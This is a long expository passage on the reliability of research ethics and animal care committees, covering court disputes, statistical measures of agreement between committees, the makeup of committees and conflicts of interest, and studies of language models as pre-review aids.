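The most direct test is to give committees protocols with known faults and count how many they catch. The careful board in the example catches 32 of the 40 bad studies that reach it, or 80%, and the other two boards catch none. GAO reported an undercover test of this kind on commercial boards in 2009, but it was too small to measure a rate. A larger test would need many protocols with different kinds of faults, because a board that spots a missing consent form may still overlook a dangerous dose.

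Specialists could also compare the protocol that researchers first submitted with the version the committee approved, without knowing which is which. If they judge the approved version safer, the committee probably made the study safer rather than only editing its wording. To learn about studies that never reach a committee, someone would have to ask researchers, preferably anonymously, what they decided not to submit and why.

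Researchers in Sweden have tried something simpler, checking the documents against the law. Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues developed a score sheet and used it on 18 documents, a mix of applications and committee decisions, to see how well researchers and committees met the legal requirements. A companion study by Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues examined whether applications contain the information the law requires and what committees do with it. If an application omits something the committee needs for its harm-benefit analysis, and the committee approves it without asking, that is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than any approval rate. The Swiss study by Vogt's group found gaps of this sort in approved applications, but it did not examine how the committees handled them.

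Time spent is weaker evidence. Ethics committee members in England gave more than 75,000 unpaid hours to reviewing applications in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25*. That is about 20 hours for each of the 3,801 studies that received favourable opinions across the whole UK in 2025, though this is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different years and areas. So much time makes it unlikely that members read nothing, but they could have spent it on the wording of consent forms.

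Researchers have seldom collected the more informative kinds of data. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 empirical studies of boards that review research on people. Almost three-quarters of these assessed administrative processes. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of them defined those terms in a way that others could measure. Only two followed boards or their studies over time, and none was a controlled trial of a review procedure. The search ended in March 2014 and covered only papers in English, so it may have missed some work.

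German research on the approval of animal experiments has a similar emphasis. The *Pilotstudie zur Praxis der Genehmigungsverfahren für Tierversuche in Deutschland*, published by the DFG, the country's main research funder, collected data on the individual steps of the procedure. The problems it identifies are delays, paperwork and uncertainty for researchers. These matter, but a board could avoid all of them by not reading applications, so their absence wouldn't show that it reviews studies well.

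### When refusals reach the courts

Researchers can challenge a refusal in court, and the resulting judgments show most fully how authorities weigh harm against benefit when they refuse a study. Few applicants sue, so these cases are not a representative sample.

An independent commission must review an animal experiment before the Swiss authorities can license it, according to BLV's *Animal experimentation* (2025). In Zurich, the canton's veterinary office approved two experiments on macaques, but the commission that advises it appealed against the approvals. The dispute reached the Federal Supreme Court, which in 2009 upheld the decision to forbid both experiments, holding that the expected gain in knowledge did not outweigh the harm to the monkeys. The commission could challenge the approvals only because it had the right to appeal, which a purely advisory committee would not have had.

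A German court reached a similar result in August 2026. A professor at the University of Bonn wanted to sew pairs of living mice together at the flank so that they shared a blood supply, then separate and dissect them after eight weeks. She hoped the work would help develop a malaria vaccine. The state authority first approved the experiment, then withdrew its approval as obviously unlawful. According to Express' *Kölner Gericht trifft Entscheidung*, the professor rated the harm as moderate, but the administrative court in Cologne rated it as severe and found that she had supplied no documents to justify it. She could still ask a higher court for permission to appeal. Approval statistics could have counted this experiment as approved, although she later lost the permit.

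The dispute over macaques in Bremen has lasted much longer, and the courts there have mostly sided with the researcher. The neuroscientist Andreas Kreiter has worked at the university since 1997. His monkeys sit in a chair with their heads fixed and solve visual tasks while electrodes record their brain activity. Surgeons first attach a holder to the skull and make openings for the electrodes. The researchers train the monkeys by controlling how much they drink.

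The state authority first refused Kreiter a permit in 2008. In 2010 Bremen's administrative court overturned the refusal and ordered the authority to decide again. An appeal court ruled in 2012 that the experiments did not violate the animal welfare act, and the Federal Administrative Court rejected a challenge to that ruling in 2014, according to DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen*. In a later dispute, the Bremen administrative court found in 2022 that the authority had not adequately supported its arguments. Among other things, the authority had not begun to assess Kreiter's recent results.

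In August 2023 Kreiter applied to continue his experiments for five more years with 16 macaques he already used and 10 new ones. According to the latest decision of the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026), the university's animal welfare officer supported the application, the advisory commission recommended approval, and the federal risk assessment institute found no alternative method. The authority still refused, rating the monkeys' suffering as severe or very severe and the likely benefit as low. The officials therefore refused an experiment that the committee advising them would have let through.

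The court allowed the experiments to continue provisionally in April 2024 because it found that the authority lacked the evidence for its own harm-benefit analysis. One expert who had assessed the monkeys' suffering worked for an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments, so Kreiter had reason to doubt her impartiality. Another had scored each source of strain, taken the highest score and added points for strains that accumulated. A total of 7 or more counted as severe. The court could find no scientific explanation for this method. As with the rabbits' scores, the rating depended on the scale's cutoffs, but here the assessor had to justify them. The authority had also not commissioned any expert opinion on the importance of the research.

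The German Animal Welfare Federation called the ruling an "absolute scandal". In *Scandalous decision allows monkey experiments in Bremen to continue*, its president objected that the court had dismissed scientific reports of high stress in the animals. His complaint has some merit, since the monkeys stay in the experiment while officials look for better evidence. But the court concluded that the authority could not show how much the monkeys suffered, not that they suffered little.

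The authority obtained more reports, including one that rated the importance of the research as low to medium at most, and in May 2025 it rejected Kreiter's objection. He sued, and in March 2026 the court again found the evidence on both harm and benefit inadequate, so it instead compared the damage that a wrong provisional decision would do to each side. According to its press release, *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (2026), the court thought ending the project would do more serious damage than the monkeys' suffering, which it could not rate above moderate on the available evidence. It let Kreiter continue but barred surgery on the 10 new monkeys. His main lawsuit was still pending.

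The missing evidence counted against the researcher in Cologne and against the authority in Bremen. The recent Bremen rulings are only provisional, which explains part of the difference, but they still show that an authority that refuses may have to defend every expert report in court for years. Approving an experiment on little evidence is less risky for the authority, because an applicant who gets a permit has no reason to complain. Officials with doubts therefore have a motive to ask for changes instead of refusing.

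Outsiders can sometimes challenge an approval. In November 2026 an animal protection association lost a case in Berlin against a brain tumour experiment on 472 mice. The court considered the experiment indispensable. *Gericht lässt Versuch an 472 Mäusen zu* (2026), published in Die Vegionale, a magazine that promotes animal protection, criticises the court for not examining the alternatives. If that is right, the court reviewed this approval less thoroughly than the Bremen court reviewed the refusals.

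The Bremen experiments are due to end because Kreiter is retiring, not because of a harm-benefit analysis. *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung* (Schirrmeister, 2026) reports that he retires in spring 2030 and that, according to the state's science senator, macaque research at the university will end with Kreiter's professorship. That will be about 22 years after the authority first refused him a permit.

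## Whether two committees reach the same decision

In both Bremen and Zurich, officials disagreed with the commission that advised them about macaque experiments. Such disagreements usually stay hidden because most protocols go to only one committee. To compare decisions, researchers have to give several committees the same protocol, then account for how often the committees would agree by chance.

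### Agreement beyond chance

Two committees that approve most studies will often agree even if they decide at random, so a high agreement rate alone does not show that they judge studies consistently. If each committee independently approved 95% of studies at random, without reading the protocols, the chance that both approved a given study would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and the chance that both refused it would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. They would therefore be expected to agree on 90.5% of studies.

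A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement that the committees would reach if each decided independently at its usual approval rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The dice-rolling committees have a kappa of (0.905 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, which is zero. Committees that always agree have a kappa of 1, and committees that agree less often than they would by chance have a negative kappa. If two committees with the same approval rates as the dice-rolling ones agreed on 96% of studies, their kappa would be 0.055 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.58, which means their agreement would be 58% of the way from chance to perfect.

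Kappa is unstable when refusals are scarce. In the table, two committees review the same 100 protocols and each refuses five.

| Protocols that both refuse | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

One more protocol that both committees refuse raises kappa by about 0.21, so a study of committees that approve almost everything needs many protocols before its kappa is reliable. If both committees approve everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the decisions are right, since two committees that overlook the same dangerous dose still count as agreeing.

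### Fifty American animal committees

The best-known test of animal committees is Plous and Herzog's *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001). They recruited a random sample of 50 US committees. Each committee sent in the last three animal behaviour protocols it had reviewed, and each of these 150 protocols then went to another committee in the sample for a second review. Committees could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until they had more information, or reject it, according to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a report on the study in the journal *Animal Welfare*.

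The second decisions were statistically unrelated to the first. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. Agreement did not exceed chance even for protocols with severe procedures, where a wrong decision harms the animals most. The reviewers judged 61% of the protocols hard to understand, badly designed, or unconvincing about why the work needed that kind and number of animals.

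This study has weaknesses. All the protocols were about behaviour, and committees may agree more about surgery or drug tests, which many of them review more often. The second committee also worked under artificial conditions, since it couldn't ask the researcher what an unclear paragraph meant and no experiment depended on its answer.

Perhaps for these reasons, the second reviews tended to be harsher than the first, and that difference alone limits how high kappa can go. If the first committees had refused 5% of protocols and the second 25%, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.27, even if the second group had refused every protocol that the first did. Plous and Herzog acknowledged this problem but found that it did not fully account for their result. If both groups had shared a sense of which protocols were worst, the harsher group would still have been hardest on those, and the two groups'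 decisions would have been somewhat related.

The committees could defer a study or attach conditions, as well as approve or refuse it, so their decisions could be correlated even if refusals were rare. This weakens another objection, that committees refuse too few studies for anyone to measure agreement about refusals, which would be serious if the only options were yes and no. A sample of 150 pairs could still miss a weak correlation of perhaps 0.15, but it would be very unlikely to miss a strong one.

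The study still shows that, in 2001, one committee's decision on a behavioural experiment was almost no guide to what another would decide from the same paperwork. Each committee may have applied its own standards fairly consistently rather than deciding at random, but the study could not detect this because no committee reviewed the same protocol twice.

### The same protocol before several human research boards

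Boards that review research on people have long differed in how often they change the studies they review. A survey of 61 institutions, published in 1978, found that 14% of boards changed every study and 22% changed no more than a third, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. But the boards reviewed different studies, so the survey can't show whether they would have treated the same study differently.

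Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, faults in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies, the boards' judgements varied, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, but they differed in the deficiencies they identified. A board can accept a design and still hold up the study over its consent form, so we can't infer from these results how many of the experiments would have gone ahead.

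The chair of one of the boards objected to the study afterwards, partly on the grounds that scientific design was not a board's responsibility. If two boards disagree about that, they can see the same faults in a protocol and still reach different decisions. A decade later, Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993) reported in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* that members of their American Psychological Association committee on research standards disagreed about whether design was a board's responsibility.

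Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) found a more worrying cause of disagreement, the political sensitivity of a study's topic. They sent university boards invented proposals for research on hiring that differed in sensitivity but treated participants the same way. Boards were about twice as likely to refuse the sensitive ones. Rosnow and colleagues recount that one university often approved a proposal without amendment while another in the same city amended or refused an identical one. Under US regulations, boards should not count a study's possible effects on public policy among its risks, so at least some of these boards were probably considering something they should have ignored.

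Angell and colleagues (2006) came closest to repeating the animal study with human research. They had three committees in one English health region independently review the same 18 applications. The committees agreed on 11 and differed on seven. Kappa was 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73. The best guess is therefore that the committees agreed somewhat more than chance would predict, but the sample was too small to rule out either chance alone or good agreement. The researchers had also picked the applications deliberately, so the figure may not hold for typical studies.

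Scientific reviewers don't do much better. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice had separate committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about 26% of 166 papers in 2014 and about 23% of 882 papers in 2021. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 37%, which puts kappa at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. However, the conference has to rank papers for a limited number of places, and many papers are close to the cutoff. Ethics boards have no quota, so they have less excuse for disagreeing. Their inconsistency also matters more, because a volunteer can't undo the harm from a study that a stricter board would have stopped, whereas an author can send a rejected paper to another conference.

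### Shared test cases in Britain and Australia

England's Health Research Authority, which oversees the country's ethics committees for health research, tests their consistency a few times a year by sending a real application to about 20 committees. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises and from a separate test, in which a trial's researchers applied to 12 committees without telling them it was a test. The trial compared two common practices around blood transfusions in premature babies and would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out.

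In *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren (2025) used the British method in Australia. They sent committees a mock request for the individual records of people in a 2018 clinical trial. The participants had given broad consent to future uses of their data in one version, while the original study had not addressed future use in the other.

| Application | Committees | Approved | Wanted changes or answers | Refused |
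|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| UK, sleep boxes for newborns who share a parent's bed | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| UK, premature babies, first decision | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| UK, premature babies, after the researchers replied | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Australia, data reuse with broad consent | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Australia, data reuse, earlier study silent | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

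The six Australian committees that reviewed the broad-consent version split evenly among three outcomes, with two committees choosing each. But McWhirter and colleagues invited 188 committees and only 18 returned their records, so the committees in the table may be unusual.

Kappa measures whether committees separate good protocols from bad ones in the same way, so these exercises, which each used only one protocol, cannot yield a useful value. Organisers also tend to choose contentious applications, since committees would learn little from an easy one. The refusals in the table therefore overstate how often committees would disagree about an average study.

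The committees' reasons varied more than their decisions. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal medicine trial raised 130 different themes, and only eight of these came up in at least half of the reviews. Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each committee's themes that most of the other committees also raised. The average was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep box study and 0.32 for the premature baby study. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5.

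A low score isn't always a fault, because a committee also lowers its score when it raises a real danger that the others missed. But most of the less common themes in the herbal medicine exercise were administrative, such as clarifications to the information sheet. Researchers who apply to two committees can expect two rather different lists of corrections, and many of those corrections won't protect anyone.

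The premature babies trial suggests that researchers can resolve many of a committee's objections if they have a chance to respond. In the other two British exercises, the committees couldn't question the researchers, and between a quarter and two-fifths of them refused approval. In the babies trial, ten of the 12 committees asked for a written response, and eight of those ten then approved the trial. All three committees that ultimately refused thought opt-out consent was ethically invalid, and two of them thought it inappropriate in any randomised trial. The researchers could have met that objection only by changing the trial.

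### Real studies at many sites

Committees can treat a test case differently from a real application. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some overcompensated because they knew about the exercise, while others said surprisingly little, perhaps because they had real applications to review. Studies that need approval at many hospitals avoid this problem because every board is reviewing a real application.

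McWilliams and colleagues (2003) examined how 31 US boards reviewed the same genetic study of cystic fibrosis. Seven boards gave it an expedited review and 24 sent it to a full meeting. The boards' ratings of its risk ranged from minimal to high.

Green and colleagues (2006) had a similar experience with an observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but 31 sites required a full review. Ten sites expedited it, one exempted it from review and one refused it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly to change the wording of the consent form. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted on those provisions.

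The boards in these studies may have disagreed because they received slightly different paperwork or had different local conditions to consider. Shah and colleagues (2004) avoided this problem by asking the chairs of 188 US boards to classify the same procedures for research on children as minimal risk, a minor increase over minimal risk, or more than a minor increase. For an allergy skin test, 23% of the chairs chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase and 27% more than a minor increase. A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs (81%) called minimal risk.

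These answers matter because a study of children that offers them no prospect of direct benefit faces much stricter conditions once a board rates its risk above minimal. The chairs answered alone, by telephone, and a full board might have talked some of them out of an extreme view. But one person often decides whether a study qualifies for expedited review, and the chairs evidently had different ideas of the everyday risks that define "minimal".

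### When disagreement is a mistake

Some of these disagreements have a right answer. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees read the word "storage" in the UK's Human Tissue Act differently, and at most one reading can be correct for a given sample. A site that exempts a study the regulations don't exempt has made an error. The two sites that insisted on making participants less safe also made an error.

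More training would not settle the disagreement over opt-out consent for premature babies. Nine committees accepted it and three did not, and both sides knew what the trial involved. A parent may think that hospitals should ask before they experiment on a newborn, or that a trial of two treatments doctors already use does not need the usual paperwork. In slides for the Australian study, McWhirter and Eckstein accept that committees can justifiably disagree about whether a proposal is ethical. They object that the decisions are opaque, and that no rule requires an appeals process for researchers who receive an unjustifiable decision.

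Local conditions can justify different decisions too. A hospital with no intensive care unit for infants has a good reason to refuse a trial that a larger hospital can run safely. Rosnow and colleagues point out that some US states set their own limits on the risks that research may impose. Boards in those states have to be stricter. A board with a good local reason should be able to state it, so that boards elsewhere can see why they need not make the same decision.

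Committees seldom write down enough for anyone to make these distinctions. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear explanation in the minutes for why similar discussions ended in different decisions. Many of the Australian committees did not explicitly link their decisions to the law or to the national statement on research ethics. We can therefore be confident that committees disagree a good deal about hard cases, but we can't be confident how much of that disagreement is error. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the rules themselves. Thomas Harter, who chairs a US board, told Kusterbeck that federal regulations set general criteria and leave boards to decide how best to apply them.

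Two committees can also reach the same decision because both trust the applicant's reputation instead of examining the protocol. *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, reports that some committees took applicants' credentials as a sign of quality and reviewed their work less critically.

### One board for every site

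The simplest way to stop boards disagreeing about a multi-site study is to let only one of them decide. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials*, a 2002 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued for this after federal inspectors had concluded that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Most federally funded research in the United States that involves several institutions must now use a single board, according to a glossary from Editage, a company that sells services to researchers. The other institutions sign an agreement to rely on that board's review. The rule has exceptions, such as when tribal law requires a separate review.

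Using a single review reduces waste. Green and colleagues estimated that their staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals for one observational study, and a single review would have saved most of that. A board that handles many similar trials can also build up expertise that a small hospital's board can't. But the rule only hides disagreement between boards, since their views stay the same and only one board is asked. If the premature babies trial had gone to one of its 12 committees at random, it would have had a 75% chance of going ahead at every site and a 25% chance of going ahead at none. Under local review, nine sites could have run it.

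The change also affects how many dangerous studies get through. Suppose each board has an 80% chance of noticing a serious fault. A single board would then have a one in five chance of missing it, while the chance that ten boards reviewing independently would all miss it is about one in ten million. The real gain from ten boards would be much smaller, because boards tend to overlook the same things and the one that notices may not warn the rest. Extra boards also make it more likely that a good study will be refused. If each board has a 5% chance of refusing a good study, the chance that at least one of the ten will refuse it is 40%.

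Two independent reviews may be a sensible compromise for the most dangerous experiments. With the same invented figures, the chance that both boards miss the fault is 4%, and the chance that at least one wrongly refuses a good study is just under 10%. For ordinary studies, a single board is probably better, provided someone checks its decisions. An overseer could check them by sending a random tenth of the board's protocols to a second board, much as NeurIPS did with its papers. This would also show whether researchers were choosing the board most likely to approve, which matters more now that the rule sends studies to boards that charge fees.

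### Precedents and test cases

Courts reduce inconsistency by publishing their decisions and explaining when they depart from earlier ones, which ethics committees mostly don't do. New Zealand publishes the decisions of its health and disability ethics committees, but according to McWhirter and Eckstein, Australia does not publish its committees' decisions, and officials there have answered freedom of information requests for them inconsistently.

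A searchable file of past decisions would help most with questions that recur, such as the risk of an allergy skin test. The chairs in the survey by Shah and colleagues could then have seen how other boards classified it and why. The file would need to include the reasons for each decision, which the British and Australian minutes often lacked. Boards that saw only outcomes would learn to copy whatever most boards do, including their mistakes. If Swiss reviewers had followed precedent, each approval of an animal experiment with no written protections against bias would have made the next such approval easier to defend.

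Confidentiality is another obstacle. US animal committees are not allowed to disclose a facility's trade secrets, so a public file of their decisions would have to omit some details. Even a private file would help a single committee, and it would be more reliable than the informal comparisons some scientists in Schuppli's study made.

The Health Research Authority uses its shared test cases partly for training. Each committee sees how its review compared with the others, and the agency uses the results to decide what guidance to write. Trace and Kolstoe think a committee that differs greatly from the others may need training or mentoring, but they warn against comparing scores from different exercises, because a contentious study lowers every committee's score. They also suggest that their score could be a baseline for testing whether a reform makes committees more consistent.

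However, consistency alone is the wrong target, because a committee can improve its score by raising only the obvious points. The organisers of these exercises would learn more if they planted known faults in each application, as Goldman and Katz did. They should also let committees question the researcher, since doing so made a large difference in the premature babies trial.

### AI tools for reviewers

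Several groups are now testing whether large language models can help with review. *Chat-IRB?*, an interview with a researcher who has proposed a model built for ethics boards, describes uses ranging from summarising applications to prompting a board to reconsider, or justify further, a decision that departs from its precedents. Such prompts are the more interesting use because they would leave the board free to depart from its precedents but make members notice when they were doing so.

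Most of the evidence so far concerns simpler tasks. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could accurately and consistently extract details such as the research design and risks to participants from Japanese protocols and consent forms. In early results, GPT-4o identified the research objectives correctly 80% of the time and the design every time, and prompts written for the task helped considerably. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, a 2025 preprint, three models answered 32 standard questions about whether the information sheets in six British trial applications met the Health Research Authority's standards. Two reviewers graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet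 was the most accurate and detected more departures from the guidance.

Both studies were small, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the results probably understate what AI can now do. They show that models were already useful for checking a document against a list, which is the part of review where human committees produce so many scattered corrections. If a model made those corrections before the meeting, members would have more time to compare risks and benefits, which they often fail to do.

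Other researchers have tried models on harder questions. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* describes a study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan in which models were potentially able to identify problems in simulated high-risk medical proposals, including problems with eligibility, the balance of risks and benefits, and the justification for a placebo. Spotting that a placebo needs justifying is easier than deciding whether the justification is good enough. All 12 committees that reviewed the premature babies trial mentioned its opt-out consent, but they disagreed about whether it was acceptable.

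The AI tools available to boards may be worse than the models in these studies. A preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues looked at 42 AI applications for ethics board work. Only four had any special training for it, one of them on a single approved consent form, according to *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*. Only five could describe a board's role, the kinds of research it reviews and the standard requirements for consent.

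AI reviewers could also increase agreement between committees without improving their decisions. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, a 2026 study, had three more recent models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rate research abstracts. The models' agreement was good to excellent with each other but only moderate with human experts, and their ratings were much less reliable on subjective criteria. The abstracts were not ethics applications, but the pattern is a concern for anyone who plans to use one model at many boards, because the boards' decisions would converge, and kappa would rise, whether or not the model was right.

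The same study argues for adding a model's rating to those of human reviewers, because an average of several ratings is more reliable than a single one. The standard Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers' ratings as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one reviewer's rating. If r is 0.3, two reviewers reach 0.46 and four reach 0.63. But the formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Four copies of one model would mostly make the same errors, and a human who reads the model's opinion before rating is not independent of it either.

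Critics quoted in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) worry that boards will rely too much on AI models and that the models will perpetuate biases. A board can reduce the first risk by having members write down their concerns before they see the model's output. The board would then also have a record of what the members and the model had each missed, and after reviewing a few dozen protocols with deliberately inserted faults, it would know whether the model was helping.

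## Who sits on the committees and whose interests they serve

Committee members can share a bias, much as copies of one AI model share errors. They might lean towards approval because they do similar research, a company pays them, their employer needs the work, or the board depends on fees.

### Researchers reviewing researchers

The law requires only one outsider on a committee, and large institutions don't go far beyond that. Hansen and colleagues used freedom of information requests to get the membership lists of animal care committees at the 25 US institutions with the most NIH funding in 2010. Twenty-one gave enough detail to analyse, and their committees had an average of 23 members. On average, 67% of members were scientists who experiment on animals, 15% were veterinarians, 8% were nonscientists with ties to the institution, and 10% had no tie to it apart from the committee. Of the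 committee chairs, 93% were animal researchers.

Two of the three authors worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes animal experiments. They declared no conflicts of interest, which is odd given the paper's subject. But the numbers come from lists that the institutions themselves filed with NIH, so the authors' views probably didn't distort them much.

The 15 or so researchers on an average committee could outvote everyone else combined, though they probably rarely need to. Hansen and colleagues think social pressure matters too. Members mostly discuss protocols face to face and don't vote anonymously, and a researcher who criticises a colleague's experiment may soon have to submit their own to the same people.

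Human research boards have the same problem. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of boards at 34 US institutions. One co-chair compared an investigator's visit to her board to a "locker room", and wondered whether friendships affected the board's ability to protect subjects. Another interviewee described a resident (a doctor in training) who kept reviewing protocols from his own department after the board warned him that his seniors might resent his criticisms and told him he could step aside. In *From anonymity to “open doors”*, an interviewee recalls a more cautious scientist, who was appalled by a colleague's protocol but unwilling to raise it with him outside the meeting. Many boards keep reviewers' names from investigators to avoid this kind of friction.

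It is harder to show that these relationships change decisions. According to Hansen and colleagues, the committees in Plous and Herzog's experiment had approved 98% of their own protocols. Favouritism could explain why the outside reviews were harsher, but so could the artificial conditions of those reviews. Hansen's group did not test whether committees with more animal researchers approve more experiments. Researchers also know best where an experiment in their field is likely to go wrong, and some compete with the investigator, which gives them a motive to be harsh.

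Other countries reserve more seats for outsiders. Hansen and colleagues report that laypeople and animal welfare experts from outside the institution must make up half of each committee in Sweden and a third in Australia. The Swedish data on requested changes don't include a refusal rate, so they can't show whether having more outsiders makes committees stricter. In the United States, the National Academies report that two national advisory bodies have recommended that members of the public fill at least 25% of the seats on boards that review human research. On a committee of 23, that would mean about six outsiders instead of two.

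### Who speaks at meetings

More seats for outsiders may achieve little if the outsiders stay quiet. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) studied board meetings at eight leading US academic medical centres. The chair and the reviewers assigned to each protocol contributed substantially, and the other members said little. The paper suggests that smaller boards might therefore work just as well. This doesn't quite follow, because quiet members still vote and may speak up on the rare occasions when the main reviewers have missed something.

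The order in which members speak may also matter. WCG's *The Science of Meetings* (2022) says that when an influential member opens a discussion by arguing forcefully for approval, the rest tend to go along, even if most of them arrived intending to vote against the study. WCG sells ethics reviews, so it has seen many such meetings, but it offers this as an observation about boards, not a measurement. The experiments it refers to polled the members of a group before a meeting and then varied who spoke first. A chair could reduce the effect by collecting everyone's opinion in writing before the discussion or by asking the outsiders to speak first.

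Outside members often find it hard to speak up. Sengupta and Lo surveyed 32 unaffiliated and nonscientist members of 11 boards. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* reports that 94% described positive experiences with the scientists on their boards, but 88% had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected. Most were also not typical members of the public, since 72% had advanced degrees.

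Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, based on the same 46 interviews, found that boards are often unsure whom community members should represent. One "community member" was a retired research director. Another had been her board's administrator and then its chair, and now worked for a small research company whose protocols the board reviewed. Some clergy promoted studies in their churches and helped to recruit participants, although they were supposed to look at research from the participants' side. Only one of the 46 interviewees was a community member, so these accounts come mostly from insiders.

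An outsider can also become an insider over time. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* (2025) quotes a board member named Slaven, who asked fewer basic questions as she got used to the jargon. She began "to identify with the professionals" and wondered who she was to question them. This is one person's recollection, but the members in Sengupta and Lo's survey had served an average of 8.4 years, which is long enough for this to happen. Fixed terms would limit it, but boards would lose experienced members, and they already have trouble finding new ones.

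Some boards give outsiders more to do. Klitzman describes one where community members sometimes serve as the main reviewer, and another that postpones a study if its lay members find the consent form unclear. Other boards ask outsiders to read only the consent forms, which boards already discuss in nearly every review. Since the assigned reviewers do most of the talking, assigning protocols to outsiders would probably increase their influence more than adding more outsiders would. They would need help with the science, and 78% of the surveyed members wanted more education.

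### Members' ties to industry

Researchers have studied money more than most other influences on boards. *Maintaining Research Integrity* (Shekelle, Ruelaz and colleagues, 2012), a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found more studies on conflict of interest than on any other question it covered about boards. In the two best-known studies, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at American medical schools and teaching hospitals.

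The first survey, published in 2006, covered 893 review board members at 100 institutions. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* reports that 36% of them had at least one tie to industry in the previous year. A tie is not necessarily a conflict of interest, because the company may have nothing to do with the studies the board reviews. On a narrower measure, *Times Higher Education* reports that 15% of members said their board had considered a study sponsored by a company the member had ties to, or by one of its competitors.

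By the second survey, in 2014, boards had improved at disclosure but not at keeping members with conflicts of interest from voting. About a third of members still had ties to industry. According to GAO, the share of members with conflicts who did not always disclose them had fallen from 45% to 20%, but 25% still voted on the studies concerned, which federal rules forbid. Lincoln Daily News reports that this share had not fallen significantly since the first survey, although fewer members had felt pressure to approve a protocol they thought wasn't ready. Some of the members who voted may not have known the rules. MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships* reports that nearly a third of members were unaware of their board's policy on conflicts.

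Votes by conflicted members probably don't change many decisions. If 15% of members have a conflict in a given year and a quarter of those vote anyway, about 4% of all members cast a conflicted vote. On a board of 15 people, that is roughly one member every two years, and one vote in 15 rarely decides the outcome. The true number may be higher, because people are reluctant to admit it in a survey. A conflicted member could also have far more influence as the assigned reviewer than as a voter, and the surveys found members who thought a colleague with industry ties had presented a protocol in a biased way.

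A board can't exclude a member from a discussion over a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reported that a study led by Christine Vogeli found many boards did not require members to disclose their ties. Practice may have improved. Of the 11 boards GAO examined for its 2023 report, nine required disclosure when a member joined and six had a way to keep disclosures up to date. One checked a public register of drug company payments to doctors, the only one of these measures that doesn't rely on members' honesty. Some of the experts GAO interviewed said there was no good evidence that such precautions lead to more ethical decisions.

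### A company that reviews itself

A company's employees have a conflict of interest in every experiment the company runs, while a university scientist with a consulting contract has one in a few studies. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, has its own animal care committee, which is probably the closest case to a technology company reviewing its own risky research.

Neuralink first ran its experiments at the University of California, Davis, from 2017 to 2020, under the university's committee. Reuters' *At Musk’s brain-chip startup, animal-testing panel is rife with potential conflicts* (2023) reports that the university's monitoring detected an animal welfare incident in 2019, and that the committee made Neuralink change its protocols and training. A public statement by UC Davis also mentions such changes. Neuralink ended the partnership in 2020, then built its own laboratories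 and set up its own committee. One current and one former employee told Reuters that the company had found the university slow and bureaucratic.

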